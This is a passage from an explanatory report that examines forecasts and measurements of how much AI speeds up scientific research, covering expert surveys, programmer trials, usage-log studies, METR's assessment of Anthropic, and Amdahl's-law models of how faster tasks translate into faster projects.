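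Clay's own rules require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians around the world generally accept it. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* applied these rules to the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026. Even with immediate publication in a qualifying journal, the proof could not have met them before September 2028. On this reading, although AI solved the problem in 2026, the question will resolve as "no" for 2027 but could still resolve as "yes" for 2030.

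Mayland had noticed the two-year wait and gave only 2% for 2027. If the answer is "no", that forecast would score 0.0004 and the median expert's 10% would score 0.01. The most optimistic tenth of experts, who gave about 45% or more, would score at least 0.2, even though they better anticipated what AI was about to do.

There is some room for argument, because LEAP's written rule does not mention the prize and requires a report from Clay that a solution has been found. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, but that matters only if it leads Clay not to issue a report.

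The Clay Mathematics Institute has already had to comment on another of the seven problems, the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November, and Clay then published its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that Clay does not consider a computer's verification sufficient and that mathematicians must also understand the proof. Whoever resolves LEAP's question may have to decide whether calling a proof historic counts as reporting that someone has found a solution.

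Small changes in wording also make forecasts hard to compare. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Before the 2026 results, 17 forecasters collectively gave this a 26.5% chance before 2030. That is higher than the LEAP experts' 20%, even though the AI had to do more and had a year less to do it. The difference could come from Clay's rules, the date of the forecasts or the small number of forecasters.

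Even an undisputed "yes" could not show who forecasts best, because a single result can't distinguish good judgement from a habit of giving high probabilities. Suppose ten unrelated events each have a true chance of 20%, and two of them happen. A forecaster who said 20% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.16, while one who said 50% every time gets 0.25, where lower is better. But on either of the two events that happened, the second forecaster scores better.

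The answers to many of LEAP's questions depend on how fast AI improves, so asking more questions helps less in judging individual skill. If AI improves faster than expected, the panellists who expected fast progress will do well on questions about mathematics, programming and electricity use. The institute will need results from questions that do not all depend on this factor before it can say much about how skilled each panellist is.

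### AI research and longer timelines

LEAP's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, was about AI's role in AI research and included LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

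The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The jump in AI's overall ability was therefore smaller than the jump in individual models' scores. Still, the panel's forecast for 2030 had held for only weeks, and the institute had previously found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems.

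By the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, panellists had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040, though most had changed their forecasts only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert's central date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

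These dates are a poor guide to when AI might transform research, because an AI system could do all the desk work of a mathematician or geneticist and still not meet the definition if its legal work was mediocre.

The same survey asked about METR's time horizons, so its forecasts can be compared directly with trend extrapolation. The median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR had just measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon kept growing at METR's long-run rate, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. Either the experts expected the trend to slow sharply or they gave it little weight.

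In a pilot survey in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of advanced AI by a large group of scientists, experts gave a 20% chance that six years of AI progress would fit into two, and superforecasters gave 8%. This would mean tripling the pace of AI development, which is the top of METR's range for Anthropic. It would not mean tripling the pace of biology or physics.

### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

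LEAP's broadest question describes three versions of 2030. With slow progress, AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems in new ways. With moderate progress, automated laboratories and human assistants quickly improve technologies such as solar cells. With rapid progress, autonomous researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, leaving about half for the moderate one.

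The 23% figure may not be a probability, because the institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25%. So would an expert who sees a one-in-four chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel agrees.

Each scenario also combines many unrelated abilities. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-winning novels and robots repair the plumbing in any home. A panellist who expects AI to transform research but not plumbing has no obvious scenario to choose. The institute acknowledges in its instructions that reasonable people may disagree with the descriptions and that some abilities may advance faster than others, and it asks panellists to pick the best overall match. Panellists can therefore answer the question, but nobody can extract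 a forecast for science from their answers. Part of the slow scenario is also already out of date, since AI produced new solutions to very hard mathematical problems in 2026.

### Scientists and AI company staff

Surveys of scientists draw on people who know how research works in their own fields. OpenAI's survey had 250 respondents, 98% of whom expected AI to speed up discovery. It used the example of a discovery that would take ten years without AI. This fixed starting point makes answers from different fields easier to compare, but the answers can't be scored against an outcome because nobody will observe the same discovery being made both with and without AI.

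With 250 respondents in near-unanimous agreement, random sampling error is under two percentage points. Selection is a bigger worry, because scientists who like AI are probably more willing to answer an AI company's questions about it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result. Scientists who know their own experiments well may not know how quickly AI will improve, which LEAP's experts are supposed to know.

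In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, Anthropic compared its own staff's expectations of AI with the public's. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mostly about how fast it will improve.

Anthropic's staff see new models before the public does, which gives them an advantage in forecasting. They also chose to work at a company whose leaders expect very rapid progress, and many stand to gain financially if it comes. Working in the AI industry does not seem enough to explain such high expectations, since LEAP found only small differences between industry employees and its other experts. The wording probably also raised the figure, because an AI system could be capable of a Nobel-level discovery years before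 anyone confirms one, particularly in medicine, where confirmation may require a clinical trial.

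## Measured effects of AI on researchers' work

Most forecasts for 2030 begin with a judgement about how much AI helps researchers today. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same scientist doing the same week's work with and without AI. To estimate it, economists and evaluators have questioned scientists, studied their chatbot logs, run controlled trials with programmers and, in one case, spent eleven weeks inside an AI company.

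### Seven hours a week

Codreanu and colleagues asked 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom how AI had changed their work. Those who saved time reported saving an average of just under seven hours a week, and they spent most of it on more research.

Converting this into an acceleration factor requires an assumption about the length of the working week. If a scientist now does in 38 hours what used to take 45, the factor is 45/38, or about 1.18. A 60-hour week would give 1.13, and a 40-hour week would give 1.21. But the scientists mostly put the saved time back into research, so they may still work 45 hours and finish what would once have taken 52, which gives 1.16.

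Scientists also have to check what AI produces. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that 88% spent more than a tenth of their saved time checking, and nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter. If checking takes a quarter of the seven hours saved, 5.25 hours remain and the factor falls from 1.18 to about 1.13.

This deduction may not be warranted. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes the seven hours as the average for researchers who reported "net time savings". If those researchers had already subtracted their checking time, 1.18 is right and deducting it again would count those hours twice. If they were thinking only of how much faster the original task went, 1.13 is closer. Either way, the average leaves out scientists who saved no time,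 so the figure for all scientists is probably lower.

What counts as checking also varies between fields. Scientists in health and the life sciences, who may have to run an experiment to check an AI's output, reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking. But a biologist who tests a protein that AI suggested might otherwise have spent the same week testing a different one. Some of what the survey counts as extra work created by AI is therefore research that scientists would have done anyway.

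According to Gamble, 41% of the scientists also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and AI raises the number it comes up with from ten to thirteen. After a year it will have 36 untested ideas and no more results than before. It gains only if the longer list helps it choose better experiments.

Whether that happens depends on how good the extra ideas are, which the study did not measure. Codreanu told Gamble that many of them seemed worth considering. But about half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most thought it was making research in their field broader and more ambitious. A backlog of safe, incremental ideas would be a poor sign of future discoveries.

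### What usage logs can show

People's memories are unreliable, so Codreanu's team also analysed about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's AI system. A classifier first removed conversations that were educational or unrelated to work. A filter then kept those linked to the occupations in which most research takes place, and a second classifier picked out the scientific work. The team matched these conversations, the survey answers and an inventory of 2,690 specialised AI models to a detailed list of scientific tasks.

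Scientists used Gemini more than their share of employment would predict. In the survey, they reported using specialised models about as often as coding assistants, so a study of chatbot logs alone would miss a large part of how science uses AI. The team relied on publication records to study the specialised models. These models are heavily cited, which shows that other researchers know about them, but citations don't measure how much time the models save.

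OpenAI's study of 1,819 academics also relies mainly on logs and gives more detail about where ideas come from. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring research directions often asked ChatGPT to propose something to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often on requests that required greater scientific expertise.

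These follow-ups are hard to interpret. A scientist may ask for a revision because the first answer was bad, or because it was good enough to be worth improving. The log also does not record whether scientists checked an answer at the bench or against a textbook. The participants had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

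The main problem with logs is that they record what people did with AI, but not how long the work would have taken without it. The 207,000 research sessions that Anthropic analysed for *How scientists use Claude* (2026) have this problem, and a larger sample would too.

### Trials with programmers

A controlled trial can supply that comparison. Researchers randomly choose which people or tasks may use AI, so that AI is the only systematic difference between the groups. Most of the relevant trials have studied programmers, who complete many separate tasks and whose work resembles the computational part of science.

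Cui and colleagues ran trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. They gave a randomly selected group access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code as people typed. Developers with access completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained most. The trials measured output by the number of changes developers made to their programs, so a developer who split the same work into more pieces would appear more productive.

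Between February and June 2025, METR timed 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they already knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. An assistant can help a newcomer find the right command but slow down someone who knows the program well and has to read and correct every suggestion. METR's trial was also small, and coding tools improved a great deal soon afterward.

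METR (2026) therefore began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in total. The table gives the results of both studies as acceleration factors. A factor below 1 means AI slowed people down.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
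| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero effect. But METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

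The tasks that developers withheld from the trial were probably the ones on which AI would have helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This kind of trial becomes harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to be in the group without it.

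METR's original trial is also a reason for caution about the scientists' estimate that they save seven hours a week, or about 16% of a 45-hour week. The developers in that trial thought they had saved 20% of their time when they had lost time, and an error that large would turn the scientists' saving into a loss. Such an error is unlikely with the tools of 2026, and scientists are not programmers working on familiar code, but no trial has confirmed the seven-hour saving.

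### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate measure of time saved can exaggerate what AI contributes, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish a data analysis and an interactive dashboard in one day. By hand, the analysis would have taken one day and the dashboard another two, so the acceleration factor is 3. But without AI the researcher would have done only the analysis, so AI added only the dashboard, which may not be worth much.

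METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast in early 2026. The median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It found public results of the AI-assisted work for two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

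Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's original trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, so it does not prove the respondents wrong. However, a forecast based on their estimate of 2 times for March 2026 and their prediction of 2.5 times for March 2027 extrapolates a trend in people's impressions.

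The number of papers published is not a reliable measure of AI's effect on research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs help researchers produce manuscripts faster but make traditional signs of quality, such as complex language, less reliable.

### The disowned materials-science paper

A randomised trial in a working laboratory that measured discoveries rather than hours would provide better evidence. In late 2024, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) appeared to have produced one. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to more than 1,000 scientists, in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

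Leading economists praised the 2024 preprint "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", and newspapers reported its findings. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the results and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Its figures are unsuitable for forecasting, even where older reports still cite them.

For about six months, the paper seemed to be the best evidence on the question. Its design was convincing and its results were precise, but readers could not check the design or the results because the company was anonymous and the data were private. The paper was influential partly because there was little else to cite.

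### Faster AI research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic also depends on private data, but METR examined them as an outside team. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

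METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This is the strongest measured case of AI accelerating research in a single field, because METR looked at how quickly the research produced better models rather than how much time people thought they had saved.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate had been about 1.7 before METR added recent models that Anthropic was using internally, so part of the speedup was not visible from outside the company.

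Other ways of doing the calculation gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models were already close to the maximum score on many of them.

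METR also had no control group. It compared Anthropic with the company's own past, and other things had changed besides AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If that share applies to the extra progress, AI alone would have made research about 1.8 times as fast.

The evidence Anthropic redacted included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important step in the argument.

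Public statements can also make a small difference sound large. In an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

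Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speedup for researchers. AI models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the speedup and its causes are uncertain.

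Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model that treats the two as equally important:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If AI does not increase the compute available for experiments, doubling the rate of progress requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster, so they need still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff there informally estimate that the speedup is about 12 times.

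The agreement between those numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the equal weighting is an assumption and staff estimates have a poor record. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much coding agents have increased researchers' output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

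If Cotra's estimate is right, making AI researchers ten times as fast only doubled the rate of progress, even though their experiments run on computers and don't require waiting for cells to grow.

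## How faster tasks translate into faster projects

When AI speeds up some of the tasks in a project, the other tasks take as long as before and make up a growing share of the time that is left. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described the same problem for programs that can split only part of their work between many processors. Amdahl's law applies equally well to research:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

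Here S is the acceleration factor for the whole project, p is the share of the original time spent on tasks that AI speeds up, and s is the acceleration factor for those tasks. As fractions of the original project time, 1 − p is the unchanged time spent on other tasks, and p/s is the time the accelerated tasks now take.

The eight biomedical researchers questioned by Hebenstreit and colleagues had spent 73% of their project time on desk work, so p is 0.73. If AI makes all desk work twice as fast, the project goes 1.6 times as fast. Making desk work 10 times as fast gives a factor of 2.9, and making it 100 times as fast gives 3.6. Even if desk work took no time, the project would go only 1/(1 − p), or 3.7, times as fast. On these researchers' average project of 72 months, making desk work 100 times as fast instead of 10 would save less than five additional months.

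### A 36-month project

Hebenstreit and colleagues use a version of the same law that works in months:

Total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

They apply it to an invented three-year biomedical project, about as long as a PhD, with 24 months of desk work and 12 months of experiments. Three of the experimental months are non-compressible. Desk work and experiments have separate acceleration factors. The table gives the project's length in months and, in brackets, its overall acceleration factor.

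| | Experiments at the old speed | Experiments 2 times faster | Experiments 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work at the old speed | 36.0 (1) | 31.5 (1.1) | 27.4 (1.3) |
| Desk work 2 times faster | 24.0 (1.5) | 19.5 (1.8) | 15.4 (2.3) |
| Desk work 100 times faster | 12.2 (3) | 7.7 (4.7) | 3.6 (10) |

If only desk work becomes 100 times faster, its 24 months shrink to about a week, but the 12 months of experiments remain, so the project goes about three times as fast. If the nine months of compressible experiments also become 25 times faster, they shrink to 0.36 months. With 0.24 months of desk work and the three months of experiments that can't be sped up, the project takes 3.6 months and goes ten times as fast.

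Faster experiments save the same 8.6 months whether or not AI has sped up the desk work. But that saving makes a 36-month project 1.3 times as fast and a 12-month project 3.4 times as fast. Laboratory automation therefore becomes more valuable as desk work gets quicker.

The three fixed months make up 8% of the original project but 83% of the fastest one. At that point, the estimate depends much more on the fixed time than on AI's exact speed. If desk work became 50 times faster instead of 100, the project would still go 9.4 times as fast. If six of the experimental months were fixed instead of three, it would go only 5.6 times as fast.

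### Where the factors of 2, 25 and 100 come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 acceleration factors from 16 publications. Most were either low (below 3) or very high (above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for desk work). They chose a factor of 2 from the low group to represent current AI as more researchers adopt it. They chose factors of 25 and 100 from the high group to represent a possible future in which AI does expert-level research with little supervision.

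The low group includes a robotic system that made 20 chemical compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, a speedup of 1.7 times. Some of the evidence Hebenstreit and colleagues cite for modest speedups comes from outside science, including a factor of 1.7 for professional writing and GitHub's own figure of 2.2 for programming.

The high speedups come mostly from demonstrations on tasks that suited the system. An AI agent took five minutes to find which genes differed in activity between two sets of samples, a job for which two bioinformatics facilities quoted 10 to 12 hours. The agent was 120 to 140 times faster, but the job was one well-defined step in a much longer study.

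Some comparisons also mix working time with calendar time. BioResearcher, an AI system that plans and runs computational studies, finished in about eight hours what would traditionally take 7 to 14 weeks. The reported speedup of 150 to 300 times is right only if every week counts as 168 hours, including nights and weekends. With 40-hour weeks, it would be 35 to 70 times. Calendar time is a fair measure of how soon a result arrives, but people usually spend part of those weeks on other work.

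Reported speed-ups depend on conditions as much as on the baseline. In actual use, including shipping delays, one protein-engineering system took six months to complete projects that otherwise take 6 to 12, so it was at most twice as fast. Its developers thought it could be three to six times as fast with better planning and, in the best case, 15 to 50 times as fast with continuous operation. A company that runs laboratories for remote customers claimed to produce data 90 times faster but only to halve the time to publication, from 1.96 years to one. The smaller figures are the better guide to how long a project takes, and Hebenstreit and colleagues themselves warn that the larger ones often reflect optimised conditions or single sub-tasks.

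The eight researchers also doubted some of the speedups. All seven who assessed experiment design thought a 100-fold speedup was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same about generating hypotheses, and seven of the eight thought a 25-fold speedup was too high for running experiments. They found large speedups more plausible for ethics approval and writing papers. Their judgments are not an independent test of what AI can do, but they knew which steps had delayed their own projects.

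### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones, Lukas Althoff and six colleagues, 2026) is the full report on the 207,000 research sessions covered in the company's *How scientists use Claude*. It estimates how much more research a fixed budget could produce, not how much sooner a project would finish.

Park's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, describes the data. The sessions came from individual subscriptions in August and September 2026. A language model assigned each session to a task in SciNet, a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields with estimates of how long researchers spend on each. On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, the model chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time.

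Scientists used Claude most for analysing data. This takes up 27.6% of their research time but accounted for 33.7% of ordinary Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. Gathering data takes slightly more of their time, 28.6%, but made up less than 12% of sessions with either product. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that the 528 scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked generating ideas first and gathering data second in importance for research results. Generating ideas accounted for only 4.2% of Claude sessions, though scientists may also develop ideas in sessions classified as other tasks.

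For the scenarios, Anthropic also had to estimate what share of each task AI could do, and 凤凰网's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026) describes how it did so. Anthropic compared tasks in pairs to judge which AI could do better, and turned the results into a ranking much like chess ratings. It then used the ranking and the survey's five levels of AI involvement to estimate whether AI could replace 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the human hours in each task. If everyone made full use of today's AI, it could take over between 27% and 52% of researchers' hours, with a median of 38%.

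AI's work also costs money. Anthropic assumed that a researcher costs $95 an hour, an agent costs $30 an hour, and the agent needs 0.2 hours to do an hour of human work. On these assumptions, the agent does $95 worth of work for $6, about a sixteenth of the cost. The table shows research output as a multiple of today's, with the budget unchanged.

| Field | Today's AI, used everywhere | AI does 75% of non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
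|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | About 7 | 15 to 16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | Nearly 8 | 15 to 16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |

Physical work takes up 38 to 41% of research hours in fields such as chemistry and biomedicine, but only about 4% in most others. The arts also gain little from today's AI, a factor of 1.35, because the models are weak at interpretation. With full automation, the arts would gain as much as statistics, while chemistry would still gain far less.

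The maximum of 16 is the ratio of the two costs, not a measure of speed. If AI cost half as much, the maximum would double, according to 凤凰网. An agent that needs 12 minutes for an hour's work is five times as fast as a person, so one agent working alone would finish a project in a fifth of the time, even though the budget could pay for 16 times as many projects. Several agents working in parallel might finish sooner still if the tasks do not depend on one another.

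The estimates for today's AI are close to what Amdahl's law gives. If s is set to the cost ratio of 15.8, replacing 27% of hours gives a factor of 1.34, and replacing 52% gives 1.95. But Anthropic's estimate of 3 to 4 for chemistry with full automation is higher than the law allows, because the factor can't exceed 2.5 if 40% of the work is physical and stays as it is.

Its economic model presumably lets researchers compensate for scarce laboratory time by doing more of the work AI has made cheap, such as analysing more data before choosing each experiment. Even if the whole budget went to laboratory work, it would pay for only 2.5 times as many hours, so each hour would have to yield 1.2 to 1.6 times as much as it does now. That could happen, but it is an assumption about how research responds to AI that the session data do not test.

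Park points out that language models produced most of the study's key measures and that Anthropic was analysing its own product. The scenarios also do not fully account for spending on equipment and materials or the quality of hypotheses, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Expensive materials would reduce the gain most in the laboratory sciences, where it is already smallest.

Anthropic presents the results as scenarios, not forecasts, and gives no date for full automation. About 40% of the scientists in its survey expected AI to carry out entire research projects independently by 2030, and 64% expected this by 2035, while 16% thought it would never happen. Most respondents worked in the life and health sciences and already used AI. Even if the 40% are right, their fields would still be closer to the chemistry row of the table than to the statistics row.

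### The novelty bottleneck

Physical work isn't the only thing that can keep p below 1. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that people will remain a bottleneck even in work done entirely on computers, because AI can't always guess what they want. Liang treats a task as a series of decisions and calls a decision novel if the AI can't reliably predict the person's intention. A person must then specify what to do. People also have to check the output, correct errors and divide the work into suitable pieces:

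H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

H is the total human effort, E is the number of decisions, and ν is the share of decisions that are novel. The other three terms are the effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and dividing up the work. Since everything is multiplied by E, a task with twice as many decisions takes twice as much human effort, however good the AI is. By Amdahl's law, if people spend a tenth of the original time on novel decisions and AI can't shorten that part, AI can make the work at most ten times as fast.

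In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel. Each decision takes a person an average of 0.84 units of effort with an ordinary agent, and 0.36 units with a far more accurate agent that catches 80% of its own errors. Specifying the novel decisions takes 0.30 of those 0.36 units, so improving the agent's accuracy further would save very little effort.

Liang acknowledges that the result is "essentially bookkeeping", since it follows from the assumptions. The simulations use chosen values and do not measure how much of real research is novel. For forecasting projects of roughly today's size, the human effort needed per decision also matters more than the fact that total effort grows with the task, and the effort per decision can fall substantially. An agent that gets 99% of steps right can take 22 steps and still have at least an 80% chance of having made no mistakes. At 99.9% it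 can take 223, so a person needs to check only about a tenth as often.

The model's assumptions may also be wrong. One high-level instruction may settle many later decisions, a computer may do the checking, or the agent may learn what the person wants as it works. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail because of this learning, which would shrink the novel share over the course of a task.

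Mathematics already departs from the model in the other two ways. A request to prove a particular theorem is short, but it determines what counts as success for every later step, and Lean can check the proof. AI's results in 2026 are therefore better read as showing that the novel share, in this sense, can be tiny even when the mathematics is very original than as contradicting Liang. The novel share is probably larger in exploratory research, where people decide what they want as results come in. The model also leaves out physical delays, which would add time beyond the human effort.

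### Assumptions that make the estimates too high or too low

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel working together, used the same formula to forecast AI's effect on economic productivity. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that they reached very different conclusions because they used different assumptions. The tenfold speedup of the 36-month project is just as sensitive to its assumptions, as some hypothetical changes to it show.

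| Change to the fastest version of the project | Length in months | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.6 | 10 |
| Checking AI's work adds two months | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Half of the desk work becomes only 2 times faster | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Eight months of the desk work are waiting that AI cannot shorten | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| Simulation replaces half of the experimental work | 1.9 | 19 |

The formula has no separate term for checking, so its estimate is too high if checking AI's output adds time. Hebenstreit and colleagues say that a fair comparison must include the work of validating what AI proposes. The two-month figure is a guess, but scientists already report spending part of the time they save on checking. A hypothesis that fails only when it is tested in the laboratory also wastes more time than a bad paragraph.

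Using one factor for all desk work has the same effect. If half of it becomes 100 times faster and the other half only twice as fast, desk work goes about four times as fast, not the 51 times you would get from an ordinary average, because the slow half takes up nearly all the remaining time. A few spectacular demonstrations are therefore weak evidence about the whole project unless AI does nearly as well on everything else.

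Waiting causes the largest loss in this example. The eight months of waiting combine 50 days for ethics approval, the shortest average, with the 199 days between preprint and journal publication. Hebenstreit and colleagues count both as compressible desk work. Other scientists can use a preprint before a journal accepts it, so the true loss may be smaller.

The formula also adds up the task times as if no tasks overlapped. Suppose researchers do six of the 24 months of desk work while experiments are running. The project then takes 30 months before any speedup, and making desk work 100 times faster shortens it to 12.2 months. The project becomes 2.5 times faster instead of 3, because speeding up the desk work done during experiments doesn't shorten the project.

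Replacing experiments with simulation, by contrast, would raise the estimate. Hebenstreit and colleagues left out this possibility because they considered it too hard to predict. AlphaFold has already replaced some of the experimental work of determining protein structures. If simulation removed half of the experimental work, including half of the fixed time, the project could go 19 times as fast, above the limit of 12 that three fixed months would otherwise impose. This would require simulations reliable enough that researchers did not repeat the experiments to check them, and few areas of biology have those.

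Assuming fixed task shares can make the estimated speedup too low or too high. If analysing data takes almost no effort, researchers will probably do more of it and may then need fewer experiments, which would make the estimate too low. But they may also use the time they save to test more hypotheses before they publish. They would then learn more without finishing much sooner, and the estimate would be too high.

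Output could also grow faster than the scenarios imply if AI gave researchers more time for research. By SciNet's estimates, researchers spend 63.4% of their working time on teaching, reviewing and other work that Anthropic left out when it calculated how they divide their research time. If AI freed a tenth of the time spent on this other work and researchers used it for research, their research hours would rise by about 17%, before counting any speedup in the research itself.

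The formulas also compare each project with a faster version of the same project. Liang cites Gustafson's law, which computer scientists use as a counterpoint to Amdahl's law: people given more computing power often take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Researchers may likewise use AI to take on larger projects.

*Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how the physicist Matthew Schwartz looked for problems that suited Claude. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for similar calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were correct but scientifically unremarkable at first, and Schwartz had to work with specialists in those fields to find questions they cared about. An estimate of AI's effect on research that leaves out such projects will be too low if they prove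 valuable.

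## The cost of running AI models

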